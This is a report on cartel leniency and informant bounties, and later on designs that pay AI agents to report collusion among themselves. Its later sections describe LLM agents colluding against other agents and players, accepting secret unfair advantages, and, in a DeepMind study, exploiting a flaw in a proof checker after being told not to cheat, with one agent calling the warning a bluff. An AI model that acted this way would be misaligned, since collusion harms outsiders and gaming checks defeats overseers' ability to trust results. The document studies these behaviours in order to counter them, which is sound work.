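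The closest thing to a reward for a firm is an American rule long known as Amnesty Plus, which the Justice Department now calls Leniency Plus. It applies to a firm that is under investigation for one cartel, is too late to claim leniency for it, and also belongs to a second cartel the authorities don't know about. If the firm reports the second cartel, it can get full leniency for that one and a lower fine for the first. The United Kingdom and South Korea have similar rules.

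For the second cartel, the discount works like a cash reward. Suppose a firm owes 30 for the first cartel and the authority takes off 20 because the firm reported the second. If the second cartel is like the one in the running example, this discount is enough to break it at a δ of 0.8, where the smallest reward that would do so is 15. At a δ of 0.9 the firm would need 50, which is more than its whole fine for the first cartel. The rule also applies only to firms that an authority has already caught in another cartel. And it may slightly encourage collusion, because a firm in several cartels knows it can report one to reduce its fine for another.

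### Payments to individuals

The table shows four programmes that pay bounties, meaning payments to individual informants.

| Country | Who can claim | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea | Informants, including current and former employees | Up to 10% of the total fines, with no ceiling |
| United Kingdom | Individuals, but not normally those who confess under the leniency policy | Up to £250,000 |
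| Hungary | Individuals with essential evidence | 1% of the fines, up to 50 million forints (roughly $150,000) |
| United States | Individuals, including most participants in the crime | 15–30% of a criminal fine of at least $1 million |

South Korea has paid informants since 2002. Until June 2026 they could receive at most 3 billion won, about $2 million, and the rate fell as cases grew larger, according to MLex's *South Korea puts uncapped antitrust whistleblower rewards into force* (2026). The law firm Shin & Kim describes the new basic rate as 10 per cent of the total fines in the case. The Fair Trade Commission adjusts this percentage based on how good and complete the information is.

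The change matters most in large cases. *Cap on Rewards for Reporting Collusion Abolished* (The Asia Business Daily) puts the largest possible reward in a wheat flour case at 67.1 billion won, 22 times the old ceiling. According to The Korea Times (2026), in *FTC to fine 15 firms $1.2 bil. ...*, the Commission decided in November to fine 15 financial companies 1.62 trillion won ($1.2 billion) for rigging government bond auctions, its largest fine in a single case. An informant who qualified for the full rate in a case that size would receive 162 billion won, or about $120 million.

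Britain has capped rewards for cartel informants at £250,000 since June 2023. The Competition and Markets Authority does not usually consider rewarding people who confess their own involvement under its leniency policy, but it has acknowledged that it might sometimes pay a reward on top of leniency (Financier Worldwide's *Cartel hunt* (2026) describes both policies). A fixed cap works worst against the biggest cartels, because keeping an employee quiet costs a firm the same £250,000 whether the cartel earns it £1 million or £100 million a year.

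Other authorities invite tips but pay nothing for them. In 2017, the European Commission opened an anonymous channel that lets officials question informants without learning who they are. Australia's competition authority has a similar app.

### The American programme

The Justice Department's Antitrust Division sends the money for each reward to the Postal Service, which then pays the informant, according to *DOJ Antitrust Division Announces New Whistleblower Reward Program* (2025) by the American law firm Gibson Dunn. Linklaters' *The check is in the mail* explains that this is because no statute lets the Division pay informants itself, but the Postal Service already had the power to pay them out of penalties in cases that affect the mail. The Justice Department could therefore launch the programme in July 2025 under existing law and "at no additional cost to the taxpayer".

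The required link to the mail excludes very little. In the first case to produce a reward, posting documents such as car titles was enough. Daniel Glad, who then led the Division's criminal work, said in *Acting Deputy Assistant Attorney General Daniel Glad Delivers Keynote* (March 2026) that posting an invoice could also qualify, so the programme covers every industry.

A memorandum between the Division and the Postal Service sets the terms. Ryan Tansey, who helped to launch the programme as an official and now advises companies, goes through them in King & Spalding's *The Antitrust Division's New Whistleblower Rewards Program* (2026):

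- An informant has to supply information that the authorities do not already have, but they may already know about the cartel itself.
- Several informants can share a reward in the same case, up to a total of 30 per cent of the fine.
- Informants must come forward before they receive a subpoena, and before their employer's own leniency application obliges them to cooperate.
- An employee who first reports the matter inside the company has 120 days to go to the Division and still be treated as having reported on the earlier date.
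- People who took part in the crime can claim, unless they coerced others or were clearly its leader or originator.

The last rule means the United States is willing to pay people who have fixed prices. They can also receive leniency, which protects them from prosecution. Payment is at the Division's discretion, according to the Justice Department's *Whistleblower Rewards Program* page, so even an informant who meets every condition is not guaranteed the money.

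The Division announced its first reward in January 2026. EBlock, which runs online used-vehicle auctions, had bought a smaller auction platform in November 2020. Staff at that platform were conspiring with another company to hold down the winning bids on certain cars, and showed it other buyers' confidential bids. The conspirators then relisted the cars and placed fake bids to raise the price. EBlock did not stop the scheme immediately, and it continued until February 2022. The company agreed to pay a criminal fine of $3.28 million, and the informant received $1 million, according to the Justice Department's *Antitrust Division and U.S. Postal Service Make First-Ever Whistleblower Payment*. The reward was 30.5 per cent of the fine, just above the 30 per cent maximum, so the Department probably rounded the figure.

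On the day of the announcement, a senior official spoke of a "frenzy" of people coming forward and said more news about rewards would follow within weeks or months (Latham & Watkins' *DOJ Antitrust Division Awards First Ever Whistleblower Payout*). The Department does not appear to have announced a second reward by early December 2026. That is not very surprising, because an informant receives nothing until the Division has built a case and collected a fine, which can take years.

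The delay makes the reward less valuable to someone who may lose their job while waiting. To address this problem in fraud cases, the Justice Department (2026) created a separate programme in October that pays part of the reward early, once a tip has led to criminal charges.

### The False Claims Act

The United States has much longer experience of paying people who report fraud against the government. Under the False Claims Act, which dates from the Civil War, a private person can sue a company on the government's behalf. The informant normally receives 15 to 25 per cent of the money recovered if the government takes over the case, and 25 to 30 per cent if it does not. Companies that rig bids for public contracts can face such suits, so the Act already covered some cartels before 2025.

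Informants under the False Claims Act receive shares similar to those in the antitrust programme, but they have a stronger position. They can sue even if officials have no interest in the case, and the law entitles them to a share if they win. Someone who planned and initiated the fraud may still receive a reduced share, but anyone convicted for their part in it gets nothing. However, a second informant usually cannot sue over the same facts, whereas the Antitrust Division can pay several people in one case.

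Aubert and colleagues saw the Act as evidence that bounties can be large enough to work, because even a fraction of a company's penalty can exceed an employee's lifetime earnings. One of them, William Kovacic, had proposed in 2001 that antitrust authorities adapt the Act for use against cartels.

### Why a small bounty can break a cartel

A bounty for an employee can be much smaller than a reward for a firm, because the employee has less to lose by reporting the cartel. But the firm cannot protect itself by keeping one employee quiet, since anyone else who knows about the cartel could claim the bounty.

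Suppose that n employees in each firm know about the cartel and never leave the firm. The authority offers a bounty B to an employee who reports, and amnesty to a firm that reports. To keep its employees quiet, the firm has to make silence worth B to each of them. Aubert and colleagues show that the best way is to pay each employee a bonus of (1 − δ)B in every period, where δ is the discount factor, and to stop paying if the employee reports. The discounted total of these bonuses is exactly B.

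A member that stays in the cartel therefore earns πM − ρF − n(1 − δ)B per period. A member that undercuts the others and reports pays no fine, and no bonuses either, because its employees have nothing left to sell. The cartel survives if

D + ρF + n(1 − δ)B ≤ [δ/(1 − δ)][V − ρF − n(1 − δ)B]

The bonuses appear on both sides. On the left, n(1 − δ)B is what the firm saves now by reporting, and on the right the same bonuses reduce the value of future collusion by δnB. Moving them all to the left gives

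**D + ρF + nB ≤ [δ/(1 − δ)](V − ρF)**

This is the survival condition for a reward paid to the firm, with nB in place of R. If R now stands for the smallest reward that would make a firm report, the cartel breaks when

**B > R/n**

In the running example, with a δ of 0.9, a firm would need a reward of 50. If ten employees in each firm know about the cartel, a bounty of just over 5 has the same effect. The authority can promise the bounty to the first informant only, because any employee could be the first, so each must be paid to stay silent.

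The result depends on amnesty for the firm. Without it, a firm that undercuts its partners can still be fined if one of its own employees reports it, so it must keep paying them to stay silent. That cost is the same whether the firm cheats or keeps to the cartel agreement, so the bounty does not make cheating more attractive. American practice fits the theory well here. Tansey explains that once a company has secured its place as the leniency applicant, its employees will probably no longer qualify for a reward, so the company has no reason to pay for their silence.

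Like the reward to a firm, this bounty would have to grow without limit as δ approaches 1. That changes if new employees replace old ones, because the firm must then pay each newcomer to stay silent. Aubert and colleagues work out the extreme case, in which employees stay for a single period. The firm then pays nB in every period, and collusion is no longer profitable once nB exceeds V − ρF, which is 7 in the example, however patient the members are.

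The total bounty has to be larger when turnover is slower. If a firm replaced its informed employees every 60 periods, the total would have to exceed 420 (60 × 7) to make the cartel unprofitable at every δ. With 20 informed employees, that is more than 21 each. Aubert and colleagues expect firms to respond by keeping these employees longer. Firms could also tell fewer people about the cartel, but someone has to negotiate the prices and check that the other firms keep to them.

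### What authorities pay and what theory requires

The largest bounty under the American rules is 30 per cent of the fines. The two firms in the running example pay 60 in fines between them, so the bounty could be 18. At the Korean rate it would be 6, and at the Hungarian rate 0.6. The table shows how many people in each firm would have to know about the cartel for such a bounty to break it, assuming that they stay at the firm permanently and lose nothing by reporting.

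| δ | Reward a firm would need | Employees needed at 30% | At 10% | At 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 15 | 1 | 3 | 26 |
| 0.90 | 50 | 3 | 9 | 84 |
| 0.95 | 120 | 7 | 21 | 201 |
| 0.99 | 680 | 38 | 114 | 1,134 |

The American and Korean rates could therefore break many cartels that amnesty alone would leave intact, while the Hungarian rate would rarely be enough. At a δ of 0.99, even the American rate would be enough only if each firm had at least 38 informed employees, which is more than most are likely to have.

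These figures are too optimistic because they leave out what informants lose by reporting. Aubert and colleagues suggest treating B as the bounty minus the informant's losses from retaliation. Suppose the bounty is 18 but reporting damages the employee's career by 8. The bounty is then worth only 10, and at a δ of 0.9 the number of informed employees has to be six instead of three. American law forbids employers to retaliate against people who report antitrust crimes, but it can't stop other firms in a small industry from quietly refusing to hire them.

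A bounty costs an authority much less than a reward financed by fines. In the Korean bond case, KB Securities received the largest fine, 332 billion won. If the Commission had paid KB the other 14 companies' fines for reporting the cartel, KB would have received about 1.29 trillion won, eight times the largest possible bounty. The two American vitamins fines came to $725 million, so a 30 per cent bounty would have been almost $218 million. Tansey's estimate that individual rewards could reach hundreds of millions of dollars is therefore plausible for the very largest cartels.

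The EBlock reward was much smaller, at $1 million, but the Justice Department described the scheme as worth only $16 million. If that was the conspirators' total gain and the two companies shared it equally, each would have earned $8 million. A company that had to pay eight informed employees $1 million each to stay silent would have spent its whole share. The reward was a sixteenth of the scheme's value, but it could have made the scheme unprofitable if people had expected it in advance.

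### The objection to enriching wrongdoers

Many people would think it wrong for someone to help overcharge customers, report the crime and end up richer than those who refused to take part. They might add that the money should go to the victims. Motta and Polo had such reactions in mind when they called rewards for firms politically unfeasible.

Glad replies that leniency has always given wrongdoers powerful incentives. He told an audience of competition lawyers that he had never heard such sustained criticism when their own clients were testifying in return for leniency. His argument has some force, because cancelling a fine of 30 improves a firm's position by as much as paying it 30, and a firm that receives amnesty can keep any cartel profits its customers do not recover. The objection to paying firms therefore applies partly to amnesty as well. But with a reward, a firm could gain from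 the crime even after giving back all its cartel profits, which is not possible with amnesty alone.

Glad also defends bounties as compensation for informants, who risk their careers, their relationships and possibly their safety. This is a good argument for paying an employee, particularly one who had no part in the cartel. It's much weaker for a firm, since most of what a firm gives up by reporting is future profit from overcharging its customers, which it had no right to. The case for paying firms has to rest on deterrence, because if the reward stops cartels from forming, no wrongdoer collects it.

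Governments pay individuals but not firms, and the American programme pays even individuals who took part in the cartel. Political resistance to paying individuals has weakened considerably. In February 2026 the South Korean president, Lee Jae Myung, called for rewards large enough "to change someone's life", as reported in The Asia Business Daily's *At President Lee's Call to "Give Enough to Shock"*, and two other government bodies there have set their own reward limits at 30 per cent. No government appears to have tested whether voters would accept a payment of that size to a company.

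### Whether bounties disrupt leniency

Lawyers who advise companies worry that bounties might discourage internal investigations. Leniency encourages a firm that discovers a cartel to investigate and bring its evidence to the authority. But only one company or individual can receive American leniency for each conspiracy, so an employee who took part and comes forward alone before the firm does could leave the firm unable to get it. Firms might then hesitate to investigate, because doing so would alert more employees to the bounty.

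Glad accepts that the race to report is faster but argues that this is the purpose. A company used to compete only with other cartel members, and now it also competes with its own staff. A company that spends months in committees is more likely to lose. One that acts quickly keeps its old advantages and also ends its employees' claims to a reward. Tansey adds that the danger of an employee taking the firm's place is limited, because an individual can get leniency only if the Division does not yet know about the conduct. The 120-day rule also gives employees some reason to report internally first.

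Both men helped to run the programme, and Tansey now sells advice to the companies that would have to hurry to report, so neither is neutral. But the theory supports them. Under amnesty, a firm gains more by reporting when it is more likely to be caught. If informants raised the chance of detection in the running example from 0.1 to 0.2 per period, the critical discount factor under amnesty would rise from 0.65 to 0.80, not counting any money spent on keeping employees quiet.

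A paid informant may also make a poor witness, since the defence can tell the jury that the witness profits from a conviction. Glad answers that cartel trials have always relied on insiders with something to gain, including the staff of leniency applicants, and that prosecutors support their testimony with documents and recordings. He prefers informants who can lead investigators to hard evidence while the cartel is still operating, which is also the best protection against invented reports.

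### What the awards reveal about deterrence

The Antitrust Division has received more information, but the number of tips is a poor measure of success. Glad spoke of a surge in submissions, including a substantial number of credible tips, and Financier Worldwide says they arrive almost daily. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices American financial markets and has run a similar programme for much longer, received about 27,000 tips in its 2025 financial year and paid 48 people. Those payments mostly reward tips from earlier years, so the two numbers don't give a success rate, but only a small fraction of tips seem to lead to a reward.

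A reward shows that somebody reported a cartel, and perhaps that the authority would otherwise have missed it. Rewards and leniency applications cannot show how many cartels were deterred from forming. The EBlock case is not evidence for or against deterrence, because the scheme ended more than three years before the reward programme began, so nobody in it could have taken the reward into account.

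Fifteen companies in the Korean bond cartel colluded by phone and messaging app from January 2020 to June 2023, although the country had been paying informants for almost two decades. The maximum reward at the time, 3 billion won, was less than 0.2 per cent of the eventual fine. The theory predicts that a bounty so small relative to the profits won't prevent collusion, but we can't tell from one cartel how many others the programme discouraged.

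South Korea's new rules offer a better test because the possible payment rose sharply on a known date. Economists could compare how long cartels lasted and how many new ones formed before and after June 2026, though it would be hard to separate the bounty's effect from that of record fines and the planned changes to leniency. The American programme will be harder to study because almost every industry uses the mail, which leaves no obvious comparison group of firms outside the programme. According to Linklaters, leniency applications were also falling around the world before the American programme began, so a further fall would not prove that bounties had discouraged companies from applying.

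## Proposals to pay the first AI agent that reports

No government is known to pay a firm for reporting its own cartel, but computer scientists have designed systems that would pay an AI agent for reporting its own bloc. AI agents are programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, and a bloc is a group of them that coordinates for its own advantage at the expense of outsiders. The system's operator can make every agent post a deposit before it starts work, so the money for a reward is already in hand, whereas a competition authority has to wait for firms to pay their fines.

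### Paying a traitor from its partner's deposit

An early design concerns cloud computing companies. A client that can't check a computation itself might pay two clouds to do the same job and compare their answers. But if the clouds agree on the same invented answer, they save the cost of the work and the client notices nothing. Dong, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Betrayal, Distrust, and Rationality*, analyse this problem with smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain that hold money and pay it out when certain conditions are met. They describe three:

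- Under the Prisoner's contract, each cloud gives the client a deposit. If the answers differ, an arbiter repeats the computation. A cloud that gave a wrong answer loses its deposit, and an honest partner receives what is left of it after the arbiter's fee.
- The Colluder's contract is a secret agreement between the clouds. The ringleader pays the other cloud a bribe, and both post a further deposit, which a cloud forfeits to its partner if it doesn't give the agreed wrong answer.
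- The client offers the Traitor's contract to the first cloud that reports. The traitor gives the agreed wrong answer under the Prisoner's contract, which keeps it safe from the Colluder's contract, and gives the client the right answer separately. The client refunds its deposit, pays for the right answer and adds the partner's deposit minus the arbiter's fee.

Suppose the client pays each cloud 10 for a job that costs 5 to do, and takes a deposit of 40 from each. The arbiter charges 25, the bribe is 4, and the clouds' deposits with each other are 60. The table shows what each cloud ends up with.

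| Outcome | Ringleader | Other cloud |
|---|---|---|
| Both do the work | 5 | 5 |
| Both collude and neither reports | 6 | 14 |
| The other cloud openly gives the right answer | 20 | −40 |
| The other cloud reports and receives only amnesty | −44 | 9 |
| The other cloud reports and also receives the reward | −44 | 24 |

Amnesty here means that the client refunds the traitor's deposit and pays for the right answer, without adding a reward. The traitor then earns 5 less than a colluder, because it has to do the work that a colluder avoids. The reward of 15 more than covers this gap. In general, reporting is profitable if the deposit exceeds the cost of the work plus the arbiter's fee, here 30. A ringleader that expects to lose 44 never proposes the deal.

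The reward comes entirely from the ringleader. The client collects 80 in deposits and pays 25 to the arbiter and 65 to the traitor. It therefore spends 10 of its own money, the normal price of one right answer.

But these clouds collude only once, so the traitor gives up no future profits. If they colluded on the same terms on every job, the other cloud would earn 9 more per period than by working honestly. The deposit would then have to exceed 111 if δ is 0.9 and 921 if δ is 0.99.

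Dong and colleagues ran their contracts on Ethereum, a public blockchain, for less than $1 each in fees. The test measured only this cost. Their claim that cloud providers would stop colluding rests on a mathematical argument. *Earn While You Reveal* (2023) later reused the idea in a system for finding the entries that private databases have in common.

### Reporting a plan before it happens

In *Breaking the Secret*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) propose a similar reward for robots and vehicles controlled by AI models. They assume that the manager running the system is honest. The procedure has five steps.

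1. Each agent locks an "honesty deposit" in a smart contract when it joins, and gets it back on leaving if it has behaved honestly.
2. A member that wants to report its bloc sends the manager an encrypted message. It states how many agents are colluding and gives a payment address that the reporter will use only once.
3. The manager sets up a new contract and pays in one honesty deposit's worth of money for each member of the bloc. The reporter adds a reporting deposit of the same size.
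4. The reporter names the members and describes what they plan to do.
5. The manager watches the accused agents. If they carry out the plan, the contract automatically pays the reporter and returns its reporting deposit, and the manager confiscates the honesty deposits of the whole bloc. If they don't, the reporter loses its reporting deposit.

The manager therefore advances the reward and recovers it from the colluders' deposits. In a bloc of five with deposits of 1,000 each, the manager pays the reporter 5,000 and takes 5,000 in deposits. The reporter loses its own 1,000, so its net reward is 4,000, the amount the other four lose. This is the fines-financed reward of (N − 1)F, with deposits in place of fines. The manager takes the reporter's deposit too because it doesn't know which member reported, and sparing one agent would reveal the reporter. The reporter receives amnesty through the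 payment, since 1,000 of it makes up for the lost deposit.

The manager pays nothing for a report that arrives after the collusion has begun to do damage. Otherwise an agent could collect the profits of collusion first and the reward afterwards. But the manager also has to let the plan start to confirm the report, which may be too late if the plan is to block a junction with vehicles. Members that suspect a report could call off the plan, and the reporter would then lose its deposit. Liu and colleagues reply that members that withdraw would forfeit any collateral they had posted with the bloc and that this money would compensate the reporter, but this helps only if the bloc uses collateral.

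The reporting deposit also discourages false reports, but only if the manager rarely believes them. With five accused agents, including the reporter, a false report is profitable on average if it has more than a 20 per cent chance of being believed. Larger deposits do not change this threshold, because the reward grows with them. Since the manager pays out everything it confiscates, a bloc whose members take turns reporting it loses nothing overall.

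### Whether the reporter can stay hidden

A bloc can make its members post collateral and seize it from any member that reports. In a bloc of five with honesty deposits of 1,000, collateral of more than 4,000 would cancel the reward. Liu and colleagues' solution is to keep the reporter anonymous so that the bloc doesn't know which member to punish.

They use a ring signature, which proves that an agent on a list signed a message, but not which agent. The signature also carries a tag that exposes an agent trying to report twice. With ten agents on the list, an outsider has a 10 per cent chance of guessing the reporter.

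The other members of the bloc can guess much better who reported. If no one outside the bloc knew about the plan, each loyal member of a bloc of five has four suspects, and in a bloc of two the partner can identify the reporter at once.

The bloc may not need to identify the traitor, because its members could sign a contract that destroys everyone's collateral whenever the client or manager punishes them. In the cloud example, the traitor would then lose its 60 and end up with −36 instead of 24, so it would do better to stay silent and keep its 14. Dong and colleagues assume that money moves only between the parties to their contracts, which seems to exclude this possibility. The contract would be risky for the bloc, because members would also lose their collateral if the manager discovered them without a report, but this risk is small if the manager relies entirely on reports.

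### What the experiments tested

Liu and colleagues first simulated ten agents sharing 1,000 tasks worth 100 each, with deposits of 1,000. Blocs of two to five agents either crowded the others out of the shared tasks or physically blocked their way. Without collusion, the agents completed 70.5 per cent of the tasks. Blocking by a bloc of two cut the completion rate to 62.3 per cent, and one valid report restored it. Crowding out the others slightly raised the rate, to as much as 73.5 per cent, so a manager looking only at total output would have missed the collusion.

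The experimenters fixed the number of reports in advance, so the simulation shows what happens after a report but doesn't test whether an agent would make one. In another experiment, they let Gemini 3.1 Pro, ChatGPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-V3.2 choose. With no deposit, all three models always colluded. With no randomness in their answers, Gemini stopped colluding at a deposit of 1,000 and DeepSeek at 2,000. With more randomness, collusion fell close to zero for all three only at deposits of 3,000 to 4,000.

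Removing the reward made collusion more common. At a deposit of 500, ChatGPT's collusion rate rose from 53 to 67 per cent. Without the reward, DeepSeek still colluded 53 per cent of the time at a deposit of 4,000. Removing anonymity also raised DeepSeek's collusion rate, from 63 to 85 per cent at a deposit of 1,000.

These are the most relevant results so far on paying AI agents to report, but they don't isolate what a reward adds to amnesty. Liu and colleagues describe the version without a reward as punishment alone. A reporter in that version may have lost its own deposit, and if so, part of the difference between the two versions comes from amnesty.

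The scheme was also tried on two robot arms and a small robot car, all controlled by AI models. Each arm was supposed to collect as many blocks as it could. Without the scheme, one arm offered the car a share of its profit for obstructing the other arm, and the car invited both arms to bid for its help. With the scheme, the models refused to collude and several were ready to report. The instructions may have contributed by signalling that collusion was unwelcome.

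Liu and colleagues also compare their method with two defences that detect attacks after they begin, but this comparison is less informative. They give their own method a perfect score on all eight tests, apparently because they assume it prevents every attack.

### Insuring the traitor against punishment

*Combating Algorithmic Collusion* (Banerjee, 2023) considers online marketplaces where algorithms set the sellers' prices. Its design protects a colluder that betrays the others from their retaliation, instead of paying it a cash reward. Nobody has to report, because the platform can see the prices itself.

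The platform promises that if a seller cuts its price and others then cut theirs, it will top up the first seller's revenue to what that seller earned in the period when it made its cut. To qualify, the seller must keep its price in line with the retaliating sellers' prices and sell no more than it did when it first cut its price. If nobody retaliates, the seller keeps its extra sales. Cutting first is more profitable than staying in the cartel, so all the sellers rush to do it. Prices fall straight to the competitive level, no second round of cuts follows, and the platform pays nothing.

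Banerjee proves that competitive pricing is then the only equilibrium, however patient the sellers are. The proof assumes that sellers believe the platform's promise. It covers only cartels that hold their prices steady and punish cheating for a limited time before returning to those prices.

In the running example, a member that undercuts its partner would keep earning 20 in every later period under Banerjee's guarantee, instead of the 10 it earns in the cartel, so cheating is more profitable at any δ below 1. Patience doesn't matter because a guaranteed income, unlike a single cash payment, becomes more valuable to a patient member at the same rate as the future profits it gives up. Even a guarantee of 7 per period would be enough, since a loyal member expects to earn 7 from the cartel after fines.

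However, the platform takes on an open-ended liability. If the partner retaliated by competing forever, the platform would owe 20 per period, which is worth 180 at a δ of 0.9 and 1,980 at 0.99. The smallest cash rewards in the same example were 50 and 680, respectively. The other sellers' fines do not cover the cost. Sellers may also doubt that a platform would pay, particularly if it takes a share of their revenue and so benefits from high prices.

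Two sellers might also stage a small price cut and a small retaliation, then share the top-ups. Banerjee replies that no court would enforce an agreement to share them. But courts don't enforce price-fixing agreements either, and cartels sustain those anyway.

Banerjee tested a simplified version of the rule on pairs of Q-learning sellers, simple algorithms that learn by trial and error. The sellers first learned to collude at prices 14.9 per cent above the competitive level. After further training with the rule, they charged 7.9 per cent above it, averaged over 108 simulations, and the platform never paid anything. The rule still reduced the excess by about a quarter when the platform's estimate of the sellers' costs was 10 per cent too low or 25 per cent too high. But prices did not fall all the way to the competitive level, although the theorem predicts that they would. All the sellers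 also had a δ of 0.95, so the test provides little evidence about whether the rule works at every level of patience.

In May 2026 Banerjee revised the paper as *Interpreting and Countering Collusion in Deep-Learning Pricing Algorithms* and replaced the top-ups with an "order book". The platform, or a separate buyers' group, collects customers' promises to buy at a price well below the current one. It then offers this block of sales to any seller that accepts the price. A seller that undercuts the cartel keeps these customers for a fixed time, even if the others start a price war.

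The customers provide the protection, so the platform no longer needs a fund for top-ups. But the theoretical claim is weaker, because Banerjee shows only that the order book raises the critical discount factor, not that it breaks cartels at every δ. Suppose that the running example has no fines or production costs, and that half the customers commit for five periods at a price 10 per cent below the cartel's. The critical discount factor then rises from 0.50 to about 0.73.

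In 100 pairs of simulations with more advanced learning algorithms, the order book reduced the average price from 1.65 to 1.56, compared with a competitive price of 1.47. The order book was used after training in only 10 of the 100 runs that had it. The sellers seem to have learned during training that price wars had become a weaker threat.

### Agents that watch other agents

In *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI*, Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026) present Banerjee's 2023 rule as leniency for algorithms, although the rule involves no report and no penalty to forgive. They also make several proposals of their own but have not tested them.

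The first proposal is close to an ordinary leniency programme. An agent that breaks away from its bloc and hands over its records would escape punishment "while maintaining or improving its utility allocation". Idowu and colleagues do not choose between amnesty, which would maintain the allocation, and a reward, which would improve it. Agents that report later would get less, but whatever they receive could leave less for the first agent to report, as with the European Union's discounts.

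Many of the proposed punishments could not fund a reward. A platform might lower an agent's score, take away some of its tools or exclude it from the system, which would hurt the bloc but, unlike confiscating a deposit, raise no money for the reporter.

They also suggest paying agents outside the bloc. An agent doing ordinary work could report another's suspicious behaviour and collect a bounty from a common pool once an overseer confirmed it. They do not say who would fund the pool. Other agents would work only as monitors, watching messages and prices or disturbing the environment to see whether the coordination continued.

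As with employees, a small bounty may be enough for these watchers. In the economic model, they would mainly raise the audit probability. If they raised it from 0.1 to 0.3 per period in the running example, the critical discount factor under amnesty alone would rise from 0.65 to 0.95. This would deter collusion more than a reward of 30 at the original audit probability, provided the watchers were reliable and did not join the bloc.

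Idowu and colleagues raise two more problems, both rare in human cartels. Agents may learn to collude without anything in them that corresponds to knowing it, and would then have nothing to report. A developer can also easily copy or reset an agent, so a record of past offences may be of little use. A deposit partly solves the second problem, because the developer would have to post a new one for each copy.

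### How large the deposits would have to be

The table compares what each design pays. Only the two designs that use deposits clearly offer more than amnesty while limiting the reward to what the other members lose.

| Design | What the traitor or reporter receives | Who pays | Limited to the others' losses? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dong and colleagues | Amnesty plus the partner's deposit, minus the arbiter's fee | The partner | Yes |
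| Liu and colleagues | Amnesty plus the other members' deposits | The other members | Yes |
| Banerjee, 2023 rule | Guaranteed revenue if the others retaliate | The platform | No |
| Idowu and colleagues | Amnesty, possibly with a reward | Not specified | Not specified |

Neither deposit design includes a discount factor, but Liu and colleagues face a similar difficulty because their required deposit grows in proportion to the number of tasks, much as the smallest reward in the economic model grows with δ. Their formula sets the deposit at half the number of tasks multiplied by the profit on each. With 1,000 tasks worth 100 each and no costs, that is 50,000, far more than the deposits of up to 4,000 that they tested. The formula is deliberately cautious, as it assumes that two colluders take every task and ignores the honest income a reporter could still earn. The tested deposits may well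 have been large enough for those models, but the proof does not cover them.

Suppose the two members of the running example are AI agents and the manager relies only on reports to detect collusion. If a member has to report in advance and so can't also undercut its partner, the deposit must exceed 90 at a δ of 0.9 and 990 at 0.99. Honest agents have to lock up the same amount. Unless the deposit earns interest, this costs each agent 9 per period in the first case and 9.9 in the second, almost as much as the 10 it could gain by colluding. Larger blocs would need smaller deposits, because the reporter collects more deposits, but the manager has to set the amount before it knows how many agents will collude.

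## Whether a reward would split a bloc of AI agents that amnesty leaves intact

If AI agents behaved like the firms in Aubert and colleagues' game, a reward would split many blocs that amnesty leaves intact. This is an inference from the model, since nobody appears to have run the game with AI agents. Existing experiments each test one part of the game, such as how agents respond to penalties or whether they report each other.

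### When agents expect no penalty

As with cartels, amnesty is worth nothing to an agent that expects no penalty. If the two bloc members in the running example expect no audits, a reward of 30, taken from the partner's deposit, still raises the critical discount factor from 0.50 to 0.80.

Some agents conclude that a threatened penalty won't be enforced. Google DeepMind gave 100 agents running on Gemini 3.1 Pro 71 mathematical conjectures to prove, and warned them that it would detect any cheating and give no credit for it. According to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*, only the program that checked the proofs enforced this. One agent found a flaw in the program, and within half an hour the group had "solved" the last 34 problems. Nine per cent of the agents cheated without hesitation and another 5 per cent did so after refusing. One agent reasoned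 that the warning "now appears to be a bluff", because others had cheated without consequence. Amnesty would have given that agent no reason to report, since it didn't expect a penalty.

The agent might also have doubted a reward. If the reward is paid from the other members' fines, an agent that no longer expects fines to be collected has little reason to expect the reward. Deposits would help, because the agent could see that the operator already holds the money.

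Many agents will also join a bloc when there is no penalty to fear. In *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, Zeng and Rudzicz (2026) offered twelve models a secret advantage in two four-player games and told them it was unfair to the other players. The advantage was either a private channel to one partner or private strategy tips. Ten models accepted at least 98 per cent of the time.

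Their motives are less clear. When Zeng and Rudzicz removed the instruction to maximise points and survival, GPT-4.1's acceptance of the tips fell from 100 to 14 per cent, so the prospect of winning probably drove its choice. The eight openly downloadable models did not change their answers. Seven of them accepted every offer, fair or unfair, so they may agree to whatever they are offered. Such models might also accept a reward for reporting, whatever its size.

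### How far ahead agents look

In the model, long horizons are the main obstacle to splitting a bloc, because very patient members will report only for rewards far larger than their partners' deposits. But whoever deploys an AI agent can set its horizon in its instructions.

In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) tested pairs of pricing agents based on a DeepSeek model. They told patient agents to use a discount factor (δ) of 0.95 and short-sighted agents to use 0. The agents could see each other's past prices but could not talk. The researchers ran each combination ten times, with up to 1,000 periods per run.

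| Pair | Average price | Above the competitive price |
|---|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 1.80 | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 1.62 | 10% |
| Two short-sighted agents | 1.47 | About 0% |

In theory, a bloc survives only if every member is patient enough, so a reward has to tempt only the least patient one. If one member in the running example had a δ of 0.95 and the other 0.80, a reward of 15 would be enough to break the bloc, compared with 120 if both had a δ of 0.95. The more patient member could respond by giving its partner a larger share of the profits, as with the excluded ringleader.

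The theory also predicts that a pair with one short-sighted member will compete outright, yet the mixed pairs kept prices 10 per cent above the competitive level. Part of this excess can be explained without collusion, because a seller's best reply to a high price is itself fairly high. In one typical run, the patient agent charged about 1.65 and the short-sighted agent charged 1.60, although the most profitable reply in a single period would have been about 1.55. The agents moved in the direction the theory predicts, but not all the way, so the exact sizes of the rewards calculated here should also be treated with caution.

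An operator that writes all the instructions could shorten every agent's horizon and might not need a reward, but in a market each firm writes its own instructions. The agents in this experiment also left no messages to hand over, so none of them could have claimed a reward for evidence.

Larger groups of patient agents were less stable. Three sellers charged 36 per cent above the competitive price, four charged 11 per cent and five only 3 per cent. A reward financed by deposits is largest in big groups, where an operator may need it least.

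### Whether incentives change what agents do

A reward works only if agents respond to what they stand to gain. Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, tested penalties on pairs of DeepSeek-V3.1 agents, with seven runs per condition. The price index was 0 at the competitive price and 1 at the monopoly price. With instructions that encouraged high prices, the index was 0.569. A warning that someone was monitoring the market reduced it to 0.242, and a penalty on high prices reduced it to 0.080.

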